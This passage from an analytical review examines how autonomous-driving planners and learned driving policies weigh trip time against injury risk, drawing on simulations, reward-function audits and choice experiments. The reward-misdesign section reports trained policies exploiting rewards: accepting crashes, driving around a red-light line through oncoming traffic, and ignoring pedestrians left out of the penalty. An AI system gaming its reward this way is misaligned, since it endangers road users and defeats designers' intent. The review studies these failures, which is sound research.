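Tolksdorf and colleagues present their work partly as an answer to Geisslinger and colleagues, whose planner combines the total-risk, equality, worst-off and responsibility rules into one risk cost. The planner samples a set of possible paths, sorts them into four levels of validity, and scores only those at the highest level available. If any paths stay below the risk ceiling and meet the other requirements, it scores them by adding their costs for risk, comfort and mobility, where mobility means reaching the destination quickly.

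To estimate harm, Geisslinger and colleagues first calculate how much the collision would change each party's speed. Each party's change is the relative speed of the two, which depends on the collision angle, multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 2,000 kg car and a 1,000 kg car collide head-on at 30 km/h each, the heavy car's speed changes by 20 km/h and the light car's by 40 km/h. A curve fitted to American crash data then converts the change into a harm value between 0 and 1, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

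Tolksdorf and colleagues claim that this planner ignores differences between the two sides of a collision. It does ignore differences in what each side can predict about the other, but it accounts for differences in severity, as the example shows. Their own simulations handle differences in severity less well. Tolksdorf and colleagues used a severity model based on kinetic energy, and they concede that a more suitable model would probably make the risks to the two sides differ more.

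The two planners also combine risk over time differently. Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest risk at any moment on the path, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent. Driving half a metre from a cyclist for five seconds therefore scores no worse than doing so for half a second. Tolksdorf and colleagues take a discounted average over the horizon, which penalises staying close for longer, but a brief high risk can have little effect on the average.

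Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 CommonRoad scenes, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which doesn't consider risk. They gave the ethical planner's principles equal weight, but left out the responsibility rule because the simulated road users don't react to the car.

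Since most risks were close to zero, the comparison uses the 100 highest values for each group. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner put its occupants at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but it put third parties, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at less risk. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as shifting risk to the occupants, whose risk rises by less than the risk to others falls.

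The harm from simulated accidents only partly supports this. Harm to third parties as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They did not evaluate trip time, so the ethical planner may have lowered risk partly by driving more slowly.

The responsibility rule needs testing before anyone uses it. In the preprint's formulas, the planner divides total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount for responsibility. With four road users, a pedestrian's risk $R$ adds $R/4$ to the total-risk term, while a responsibility share of one half subtracts $R/2$. On these two terms alone, the planner would favor raising the pedestrian's risk, which the rule is meant to prevent. The discount presumably needs the same division. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues,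 Kirchmair and Paulo object more generally that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenes.

### Less harm in total, more to pedestrians and cyclists

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, modified this planner by improving the neural network that predicts other road users' movements and adding a penalty based on the summed risk to the car and everyone else. They ran the original and modified planners through 2,000 CommonRoad scenes and reported harm figures for each group.

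| | Original planner | Modified planner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes completed | 70.7% | 78.0% | +7 points |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 | −19% |
| Harm to the car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 | −14% |
| Harm to third parties | 10.84 | 8.30 | −23% |
| Of which pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 | +11% |

Total harm fell, and both the occupants and the people in other vehicles were better off. But vulnerable road users' share of third-party harm rose from 29% to 42%. Wei and Wang suspect they weighted their new cost term, a version of the total-risk rule, too heavily.

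The evidence is limited, however. If harm is still on a scale from 0 to 1 per person, a single collision could account for the whole increase of 0.34. Wei and Wang also changed the prediction network and the cost function together, so it is unclear which change reduced the total. Testing the new network with the old cost function would separate their effects. The share of completed scenes is a rough measure of progress, but it doesn't measure how long the car took.

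The collision rate is also far higher than in normal driving. If the scale still represents the probability of a serious injury, the original planner causes about one serious injury every 90 scenes, so these weights can't carry over unchanged to ordinary streets either.

### A separate weight for each person

A planner can also give each person's risk its own weight. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, propose this with what they call *ethical valences*, weights that reflect how strong a claim to safety society thinks each road user has. In ordinary driving, their planner scores a move by the car's performance, its compliance with traffic rules, and a cost for converging on each other road user's predicted path. It multiplies each person's cost by that person's valence weight. If every available move would cause a collision, one version of the planner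 chooses the action $a$ that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\, h_i(a),$$

where $h_i$ is the expected harm to person $i$ and $w_i$ that person's weight. Other versions limit the largest individual harm or penalise unequal harm.

In the cyclist example, suppose the occupants' risk has a weight of 1. The car passes close if the cyclist's weight is below 0.5, and waits if it is between 0.5 and about 2.6. Above that, the car swings towards the wall, and the total risk rises from 0.5 to 1.7 injuries per million. Raising the weight on people outside the car therefore protects them at first by delaying the passengers. Raising it further puts the passengers at greater risk and gives people outside very little extra protection. To protect people outside without that added risk to passengers, a regulator could combine a moderate weight with a limit on the occupants' risk.

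Evans and colleagues suggest choosing standard situations, agreeing on the right behaviour in each, and searching for weights that produce it. They don't set the weights themselves or report simulations with them. Their method would work for the cyclist, but any weight from 0.5 to 2.6 makes the car wait in that situation, so a developer would need many situations to narrow the range. Their formula for ordinary driving also gives a collision the same penalty at any speed, so slowing down enough to hit a pedestrian at 14 km/h instead of 34 doesn't reduce the penalty.

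In the original version of the theory, *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) used valences to rank people instead of weighting their harm. The ranking applied only when the car couldn't avoid breaking a duty, such as the duty not to endanger anyone. Their example ranks children on foot highest and adult vehicle passengers lowest. They acknowledge that a German ethics commission rejects distinctions by age, and that sorting people only by type of road user might be more acceptable.

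One study simulated an unavoidable crash in which the car can hit another vehicle, a pedestrian or a wall. One setting protects the highest-ranked person unless the risk to the car's passengers is severe. Under this setting, the car hits the wall at an initial speed of 27 km/h. At 54 km/h, it hits the pedestrian, because every option exceeds the threshold for severe risk and the passengers therefore take priority. The opposite setting, which favours passengers until the risk to a higher-ranked person becomes severe, reverses both choices.

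This reversal matters for ordinary driving because the setting that seems to favor pedestrians protects them only if the car was already going slowly. The weight that determines the car's speed before a crash may therefore matter more to people outside it than the rule for choosing whom to hit.

### Varying the weights on a cyclist's safety and a driver's time

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of weights on time and the safety of people outside the car. It presents a method for scoring the paths a planner suggests, not a planner itself. The test scene is similar to the overtaking case from the expert interviews. A cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic, and the car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

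Suryana and colleagues score each path from three points of view. The driver's score falls with time spent stuck behind the cyclist. The cyclist's score falls if the car comes too close, or follows closely for too long. The policymaker's score falls as the car moves further across the line. They then vary the weights on the three scores. A high weight on the driver's score favours the small gap, a high weight on the cyclist's favours the large gap, and a high weight on the policymaker's keeps the car behind the cyclist. Small changes in the weights can abruptly change the preferred path.

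With equal weights, passing with the small gap ranks first and staying behind ranks last. This seems odd, because with no oncoming traffic the large gap would protect the cyclist better without endangering the driver. The scales are probably the cause. Once a threshold is passed, each score falls by about 18% for one more second of waiting, one metre less clearance or one metre further over the line. The method also averages the scores over the whole path, and a close pass lasts only a second or so, while staying behind lowers the score at nearly every step. Equal weights therefore set a trade-off between seconds and metres that nobody chose deliberately.

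To stop anyone's interests from being ignored, Suryana and colleagues multiply the total score by a balance factor, which is highest when the weights are equal and zero if any weight is zero. Because the factor is the same for all four paths, it can't change which path wins for any given weights above zero, and the developer can use it only as a sign that the weights are lopsided.

### Time, weights and the price of protecting others

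| Study | Test | Was trip time measured? | Were the weights varied? | What did lower outside risk cost the occupants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolksdorf and colleagues | 683 scenes, seven runs each | No, only distance covered | Three ways of counting risk; no range of weights on risk against progress | 7.5% to 8.7% more risk; distance changed by less than 2% |
| Geisslinger and colleagues | 2,000 scenes, three planners | No | No, equal weights set by hand | A little safety; time unknown |
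| Wei and Wang | 2,000 scenes, two planners | No, only scenes completed | No, set by hand | No safety, as occupants' harm also fell; time unknown |
| Evans and colleagues, 2020 | One crash dilemma at two speeds | No | Two priority rules, no numerical weights | Safety, when the car hit the wall |
| Evans and colleagues, 2023 | None | No | No, left open | Not tested |
| Suryana and colleagues | One overtaking scene, four paths | Partly, as time stuck behind the cyclist | Yes, over the full range | Nothing in the no-traffic scene, since a wide pass also saves time; injury risk not measured |

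None of these studies reports an exchange rate in minutes of added trip time per injury prevented, though researchers could easily calculate one from the large simulations by running the same planner with several weights on risk and recording trip time and injuries for each. If a higher weight made the average trip 6 seconds longer and prevented one injury per million trips, the exchange rate between the two settings would be 100,000 minutes per injury. Counting injuries inside and outside the car separately would also show the point at which protecting others further no longer lengthens trips but makes the occupants less safe.

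Such a test would still miss one of the most common conflicts, which is between saving time and protecting pedestrians the car can't yet see. Tolksdorf et al. and Geisslinger et al. both calculate risk only for road users the car has detected. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van adds nothing to the calculated risk, so the car won't slow down for them until they appear, however heavily the planner weights harm to people outside the car. For that weight to affect the car's speed past the van, the planner has to include a *possible* pedestrian with a small probability of stepping out.

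## Crash risk accepted by learned driving policies

A developer can also have the software learn how to drive. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer writes a reward function, which gives the car points for progress and takes points away for collisions. The car then practises, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts its *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, towards earning the most total points. The reward function is therefore a utility function applied step by step. Its values for progress and collisions determine how much progress offsets a collision, whether or not anyone intended that trade-off.

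The size of a collision penalty indicates little about how much crash risk a policy accepts unless it is compared with the rewards for driving. In Ríos Insua and colleagues' simulation, a 100-point collision penalty offset up to 250 seconds of saved time. Another published reward function also deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but it gives 600 points for each second of driving at 60 km/h, so a sixth of a second at that speed offsets the penalty.

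### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examine that second function, among others, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, and propose a check that needs no training run. The check adds up the points the function gives to each of three trips: one where the car arrives safely, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, so the parked car should score higher than the one that crashes.

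Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in depth, mostly using details that the papers' authors supplied. For nine of the ten, it was possible to compare the scores for crashing and staying parked, and in seven of those nine, crashing scored higher. One of the seven was written for a racing video game, so it should not be judged by road safety standards.

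The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how a learned policy can come to accept crashes. Its reward function gives the car 1 point per metre. On Knox and colleagues' reading, it deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which the car regains by driving 0.02 mm. Leaving the lane in the crash deducts another 2 points. A car that crashes after 500 m therefore still finishes with about 500 points, compared with zero for a parked car.

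### From points to kilometres per collision

If the parked car does score higher than the crash, the next step is to find how much crash risk the function accepts. Let $G$ be the total points for a trip and $p$ the probability of arriving safely. The function is indifferent between driving and parking when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

At that point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the distance. For a trip of length $L$, the distance per collision is therefore

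$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L.$$

In an example conversion with invented numbers, a trip is 5 km long, the car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 1,000 for a collision, and a parked car scores 0. A successful trip earns 50 points and a crash halfway scores $25 - 1{,}000 = -975$. Driving and parking score equally when the probability of a successful trip, $p$, is 0.951, or 19.5 successful trips per crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives $20 \times 5 = 100$ km per collision. A policy that crashes every 101 km would therefore score better than leaving the car parked. With a reward this simple, the break-even distance is always the penalty divided by the points per kilometre.

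The table gives Knox and colleagues' totals for four of the published functions.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Distance per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (CARLA) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none, as the crash beats parking |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | none, as the crash beats parking |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

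(The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its own formula gives −2,342, and only that value leads to the published 1.02 km.)

All nine functions accept more crashes per kilometre than Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest, for driving through a crowd, accepts about 2,000 times as many. Their estimate for the drunk teenager is roughly one crash per 2,000 km. They assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would crash about once every 75,000 km. To match that level of safety, the invented function above would need a penalty of 750,000 points instead of 1,000.

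The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd-driving function. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, which leave out many minor bumps, while the 1.02 km is for a collision at under 5 km/h. The function's penalty grows with the square of speed, and the same calculation gives about 32 km for a collision at 30 km/h. The 1.02 km also depends on the 120-second time limit used by Knox and colleagues. The function subtracts a point per second and gives no reward for arriving, so parking scores badly only because the parked car loses points until the limit is reached. With a limit of 60 seconds, 1.02 km becomes 3.2 km. Both results are still far below 2,000 km, so the finding holds.

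### What the policy does with a low penalty

The indifference point marks the worst driving that still scores better than not driving. A policy trained on the same function may drive far better than that, because it can often avoid a crash while losing very few points.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes cars trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in simulated traffic where the other moving vehicles use the same policy. A car earns 0.25 points at each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. At the strictest setting, a collision at 50 km/h loses the car 2.4 points. By the shortcut above, a collision roughly every 0.7 km is acceptable under these rewards. Yet Gigaflow, the earlier system whose reward terms the paper largely follows, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

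So a low collision penalty doesn't make a car reckless by itself, but it matters where driving safely takes longer, as it does at the parked van. The intersection function deducts 0.01 points per 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, which makes a collision equivalent to 200 seconds of delay. Passing the van at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 1.8 seconds, so 50 km/h scores better until the added chance of hitting somebody reaches about 1 in 110. The crowd-driving function is much stricter, treating a collision at 32 km/h as equivalent to 22 hours, or about 1,300 minutes. But the higher speed saves 30,000 minutes per additional collision, so 50 km/h scores better under this function too.

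A crash usually also ends the simulated trip, so the car loses the points it would have earned afterwards. How much this loss discourages crashing depends on the *discount factor*, which makes later points count for less. One of the audited functions gives up to 1 point per 0.1-second step and subtracts 1 point for a crash. Each step counts 1% less than the one before, so all the future driving that a crash cuts off is worth at most 100 points, the undiscounted total for ten seconds of perfect driving. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculation because they see it as an aid to training and not as part of the task, but the policy still learns from the discounted points.

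### Why developers set low penalties

A small crash penalty has a practical purpose early in training, when the car crashes constantly. If the penalty is too large, the best policy the car can find is to stand still. Knox and colleagues respond that a developer can start with a policy that already drives tolerably, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

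Sisask and colleagues instead draw the size of the collision penalty at random for each simulated driver and give it to the policy as an input. This makes the traffic varied, since some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else and others largely ignore them. It also lets one trained network make many different trade-offs between avoiding collisions and other goals, and whoever runs the car can choose one after training. In their tests, they set every coefficient to its maximum.

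Most developers seem to set their weights by trial and error. Knox and colleagues received descriptions of this process for eight papers, and in all eight the developers had adjusted the weights or attributes until the policy drove satisfactorily. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) still describes tuning weights over repeated training runs, with priority given to avoiding collisions. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest collision penalty is a constant set by hand, and safety standards such as ISO 26262 contain no definition of safety that could replace it. Weights tuned in simulation may also not suit real streets, where hazards are much rarer.

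Tuning can also miss a harm that the reward function leaves out. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) retrained three methods with no penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. One method learned to maximise progress and largely disregarded these road users, and another hit them about 600 times during training. A smaller omission occurred in Tartu, where the simulator marked a red light with a line across the incoming lane only, and some cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues watched.

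### A limit on expected risk

Instead of pricing collisions, a developer can limit them. In *safe reinforcement learning*, the car collects points as before but also runs up a separate cost for risk. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ whose expected cost $D(\pi)$ stays within a limit $\eta$. A common way to do this is to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\bigl[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\bigr].$$

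Training raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. $\lambda$ is still an exchange rate, since it is the number of points deducted for each unit of cost, but training sets it based on how much risk the developer chooses to allow.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied this to risk for different road users. In their *ethical mode*, the cost is an equally weighted sum of the average risk, the inequality between people's risks and the worst possible harm. These are three of Geisslinger and colleagues' rules, and the harm formula is also theirs. In the *selfish mode*, the cost includes only risk to the car itself. The *standard mode* has no risk cost.

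The reward function gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Driving at the desired speed earns 0.7 points per step, so if a step lasts 0.1 seconds, about two seconds of driving at that speed offsets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Protection therefore has to come mostly from the limit on cost.

Li and Okhrin trained the policies in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in six American cities, then tested the policies on 75 further scenes. Harm again ranges from 0 to 1.

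| Mode | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The selfish and ethical modes both put everyone at much less risk than the standard mode. The selfish mode protects others too, because avoiding a collision protects everyone who would have been involved. At each limit, the ethical mode puts other people at 17% to 44% less risk than the selfish mode does.

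Li and Okhrin also conclude that a car that protects others is itself safer than a selfish one. That holds at the two stricter limits but not at 1.0, where the selfish car has the lower risk. I am cautious about this conclusion even at the stricter limits.

The same cost limit is probably tighter for the ethical car, because its cost includes harm to everyone and ignores how unlikely the worst harm is, so the selfish car may simply have had more room to take risks. Risk also varies widely between scenes. For other people's risk, the spread is often as large as the average.

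Li and Okhrin report no trip times, so how much time the ethical mode adds is unknown. Acceleration stayed within comfortable limits in both modes. The training rewards can't be used to estimate the added time, because Li and Okhrin compare them only between learning methods within the ethical mode. The reward also combines speed, arrival and collision penalties, so a slower car that crashes less can earn the same total. Two of the test scenes suggest some delay. In one, the ethical car stays behind a cyclist, while the standard car squeezes past against dense oncoming traffic. In the other, the ethical car has priority but gives way to a car turning onto the main road. The standard car keeps its speed there and collides.

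A limit on risk also works only if the trained policy meets it. Risk is close to zero at most steps, so the policy has few dangerous moments to learn from. Li and Okhrin replayed those moments more often during training, and without this the policy broke its limit. Even a policy that meets the limit does so on average, so it can be very careful in most scenes and dangerous in a few. Regulators also can't convert a limit of 0.6 on a sum of three ethical terms into an expected number of injuries, as they could with a limit set in injuries per million kilometres.

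### Thresholds in order of priority

An older alternative applies a limit to every decision. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rank the objectives and give each a threshold $\tau_i$. For each objective, the car learns a value $Q_i$ for every action, which is the total reward it can expect on that objective afterwards. It then replaces this value with

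$$\hat{Q}_i = \min(\tau_i, Q_i),$$

so that all actions above the threshold tie. The car keeps the actions with the best clipped value on the first objective and uses the next objective to choose among them.

Suppose a car puts safety first and trip time second, and that passing a van at 50, 40 or 30 km/h has invented safety values of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.1, in collisions per million passes. With a threshold of −0.5, the clipped values are −1.0, −0.5 and −0.5, so the two lower speeds tie on safety and the car takes the faster one, 40 km/h. With a threshold of −0.05, all three values are below the threshold, so clipping leaves them unchanged and the car takes the safest speed, 30 km/h.

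*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same method for driving among pedestrians and leaves the last objective without a threshold. Like any risk ceiling, the method ignores safety once an action meets the threshold. It also needs very accurate learned values. To tell 50 km/h from 40 in the example, the network has to distinguish one collision in a million passes from one in three million, and its training will have included very few collisions at either speed.

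### Progress and harm in recent experiments

Some newer studies report both progress and harm, but seldom in units that can be used to calculate how much of one is traded for the other. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk term to the reward function. In dense simulated traffic, the collision rate fell from about 62% to 38.8%, while the car maintained an efficient speed. With a collision rate still this high, the result is little help in estimating how much longer trips would take if an already safe policy were made safer.

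*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) gives progress a weight of 1 and collisions a weight of 20. After fine-tuning, the progress score improved by 16% and the collision score by 69%, but the score for keeping close to 10 m/s worsened by 19%, which the paper attributes to more cautious speeds. That explanation seems inconsistent with the gain in progress, since a car that gets further in the same two seconds has driven faster on average.

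Combined benchmark scores are even harder to interpret. *CARE-Drive* (2026) varies a safety-dependent bonus for progress, and its best setting raises a combined score by only 0.1 points, to 88.84. A change that small could result from a larger loss of safety offset by a gain in progress, or the reverse. *STEER* (2026) compares one trained model under three settings and finds no trade-off between time-to-collision and progress. Its stored results don't include collision counts, so they can't be used to calculate a collision rate.

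*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports nearly collision-free training and high efficiency. In its score for the finished policy, a perfect step earns about 1 point and a collision loses as many points as the trip has steps, so one collision cancels about one perfect trip. By Knox and colleagues' method, this penalty implies an accepted crash rate of one collision per trip length driven.

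*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) comes closest to testing different weights, though its simulated road users are meant to create test scenes, not to drive a real car. With equal weights on speed, collisions and reaching the goal, 18.4% of runs ended in a collision and 71.2% reached the goal. With weights that adapt to the situation, 8.3% ended in a collision and 81.2% reached the goal. Since both results improved, the equal weights had left room to improve safety and progress together. The trade-off between the two can be measured only once a policy is good enough that more of one means less of the other.

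## What surveys and choice experiments say about the weights

Simulations can show how a car drives with given weights, but not which weights to give it. One option is to ask the public. Comparing swings or looking for points of indifference works for one decision maker but takes a long interview, so researchers who want answers from hundreds of people mostly run *discrete choice experiments*. Each participant chooses among a few described outcomes, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate the weights from those choices.

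### How choices become weights

The usual model is the *logit*. It gives each option a utility $V$, a weighted sum of its attributes, and assumes that people pick the option with the higher utility, apart from random influences that the researcher can't observe. If these follow a standard distribution (the Gumbel), the share of people who choose option A over option B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

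Equal utilities give an even split, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Turned round, the formula gives the difference in utility as $\ln\bigl(P/(1-P)\bigr)$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city asks residents to choose between two settings for its robotaxis. Setting A makes each trip 4 minutes shorter but injures more people outside the car. When A adds 40 injuries per million trips, 60% of residents choose it. When it adds 60, only 40% do. Let $b_t$ be the utility of a minute saved and $b_h$ the utility lost per additional injury per million trips. Then

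$$4b_t - 40b_h = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405, \qquad 4b_t - 60b_h = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} = -0.405.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $b_h = 0.0405$, so $b_t = 0.507$. One injury per million trips counts as much as $0.0405/0.507 = 0.08$ minutes per trip, or 80,000 minutes per injury.

If the residents had answered less consistently, splitting 55–45 and 45–55, both coefficients would be about half as large, but the exchange rate would still be 80,000. Researchers can therefore compare ratios of coefficients between groups, but not the coefficients themselves. Real experiments have more questions than coefficients, so researchers choose the coefficients that make the observed answers most likely.

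A 60–40 split between options A and B could mean that everyone is unsure and leans slightly towards A, or that 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The basic logit can't distinguish these cases. A *random parameter logit* uses repeated answers from the same people to estimate how much the weights vary from person to person.

### Passengers against pedestrians

In a Swedish choice experiment on automated cars, *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024), Habla, Kataria and colleagues analysed 12,815 choices by 1,317 members of an online panel. In the scenario, a self-driving car is travelling at the speed limit when a rock falls in front of it. The car can either hit the rock, killing everyone inside, or swerve and kill everyone on a pedestrian crossing. Each participant saw ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians, and decided as an impartial spectator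 how to program the car.

The utility of continuing is a constant plus a coefficient times the number of passengers, and the utility of swerving is a coefficient times the number of pedestrians. For adults who cross lawfully, the constant is 6.21 and the coefficients are −1.87 and −1.97. An additional pedestrian therefore counts as much as $1.97/1.87 = 1.05$ passengers, which is statistically indistinguishable from equal value. But the constant is worth another 3.3 passengers, so the average respondent gives up 4.4 passengers to save the first pedestrian. With four passengers in the car the pedestrian lives, and with five the car swerves. (The paper's introduction puts the switch at four, but 4.4 implies five.)

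Two other groups of participants, assigned at random, saw pedestrians who cross on a red light or pedestrians who are ten-year-old children.

| | Adults crossing lawfully | Adults crossing on red | Children crossing lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that spared the pedestrians | 78% | 61% | 89% |
| Respondents who always spared the pedestrians | 53% | 36% | 66% |
| Respondents who always spared the passengers | 8% | 22% | 3% |
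| Passengers given up per additional pedestrian | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
| The same, from the basic logit | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| Passengers given up for the first pedestrian | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

To take a weight from this table, a developer has to decide whether a pedestrian counts as much as one passenger or as much as four, which depends on what the constant represents. Participants may think passengers should bear the danger because their car created it, in which case the constant belongs in the weight on outside harm. Or they may dislike a car changing course to kill someone, which is irrelevant to how fast a car should pass a parked van. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the rock is always straight ahead and the car can spare the pedestrians only by staying on course. According to Habla and colleagues, Frank and colleagues (2019) varied the car's default path and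 found that this made no difference to people's decisions, which counts against the second explanation.

*Are Some Lives More Valuable?*, by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, did not use swerving scenarios and gives a figure in between. Respondents chose between road-safety investments that would save different people. They valued a saved car driver 17% to 31% less than a pedestrian of the same age, so one pedestrian counted the same as 1.2 to 1.45 drivers. This figure is probably the better guide for ordinary driving, because a road investment, like a policy on speed, lowers risks before anyone knows who would have died.

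If the ranges for both kinds of harm are equal, one injury outside the car counts as much as eight inside under the imaginary regulator's standard. That is more than the 5.9 passengers that respondents gave up even for the first child. The manufacturer in the same exercise counted its passengers 3.5 times as much as people outside. No group of Swedes gave passengers nearly that much weight on average, even when the pedestrians were crossing on red. With a trip-time weight of 0.1, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson's ratio would divide the remaining 0.9 into about 0.4 for harm inside the car and 0.5 for harm outside. Neither study gives a reason to set the trip-time weight at 0.1.

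The finding of equal value at the margin is also less secure than its narrow confidence interval (0.93 to 1.17) suggests. In the group with lawful adults, 61% of respondents made the same choice every time, whatever the numbers, so their answers give only a limit on their exchange rate between passengers and pedestrians. Another 24% always saved the larger group, which amounts to valuing everyone equally. The estimate of 1.05 probably depends heavily on their answers.

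The extra value of a child depends heavily on the statistical model. It is 45% in the random parameter logit but only 6% in the basic logit. The random parameter logit fits the data much better, but Habla and colleagues had to assume how the weights are distributed across people. They tried two other distributions. One failed to produce an estimate in two of the three groups, and they judged the other's results implausible. The number of passengers given up for the *first* child hardly changes between the random parameter and basic logits, so it is clear that participants favour children.

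The results for crossing on red give a rough size for the discount in the responsibility rule, which gives less weight to a person's risk if they helped create the danger. Compared with a lawful pedestrian, the discount is 46% for the first pedestrian crossing on red and 18% for an additional one. In a rail safety survey cited by Habla and colleagues, Covey and colleagues (2010) found a discount of about 50% for people who were to blame for their accident, but none when the person was a child. Anyone who uses public opinion to defend a responsibility rule should therefore exempt children.

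### What people approve of and what they buy

Participants in these experiments choose as spectators rather than as buyers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked people to consider both roles. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* shows the kind of situation they used, in which a car must kill either a pedestrian or its own passenger. People approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians but, as Habla and colleagues summarise the result, wouldn't buy one.

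If each manufacturer sets the weights by what sells, cars will protect their passengers more than buyers themselves think is right. That is a reason for a regulator to set the weights, but people may keep driving themselves if they dislike the cars the regulator allows.

The dilemma may be much milder in ordinary driving, where protecting pedestrians means a few seconds' delay or slightly more risk for the buyer, not certain death. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations, a car that took everyone's risk into account exposed its occupants to about 8% more risk and made almost the same progress. Krügel's survey suggests at least some buyers might accept such a car.

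Pieters (2019), in the Delft master's thesis *Morality in the preference for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied a choice closer to an actual purchase. The 391 Dutch respondents chose between packages of extra lease-car features costing €10 or €20 a month. Some features, such as emergency braking for pedestrians, mainly protect other people, while others offer comfort or luxury. Respondents also rated how much each package would improve their own safety, their comfort and the safety of others.

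Respondents saw that some driver-assistance packages do more than others to protect other road users. By Pieters's model, 8% of people would say that a package with only adaptive cruise control makes other road users a lot safer. Adding emergency braking for cars raises this to 17%, and adding emergency braking for pedestrians raises it to 27%. Since each package has a price, a choice model can convert the weight people put on others' safety into euros a month. That weight differed significantly between respondents, so an average price would hide a lot of disagreement. Ratings of own safety and others' safety were also correlated (0.61), so it is harder to tell which one people are paying for.

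Evidence from actual purchases is less encouraging. Pieters cites a Dutch study by Harms and Dekker (2018) of business drivers who had assistance systems in their cars. Only 12% gave road safety as the most important reason for having them, compared with 37% who named comfort. Another 42% said the systems had come as part of a package. None of this evidence involves trip time, and converting a price in euros into minutes would require a monetary value of time like those governments use.

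### How trip time dropped out

A group of Dutch researchers has tried to build a complete utility function for automated vehicles from public judgments. They first looked at which attributes people consider relevant. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), 100 participants from a university campus rated attributes from 1 to 5 in traffic scenarios, half of which were life-or-death situations and half ordinary driving.

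Participants rated the relevance of arrival time at 2.0 in the life-or-death scenarios and 2.4 in ordinary driving, compared with 4.6 and 3.9 for physical harm. They generally argued that safety should always come before arriving on time. In ordinary driving, they rated even damage to the car (3.8) as far more relevant than arrival time. The researchers object that cars are meant to get people somewhere in reasonable time, since otherwise everyone could walk.

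These ratings, like any direct statement of importance, can't be used to derive a weight, because the participants didn't know how many minutes or how much harm was at stake. Someone who rates time at 2 and harm at 5 may still want the car to drive at 30 km/h instead of 10.

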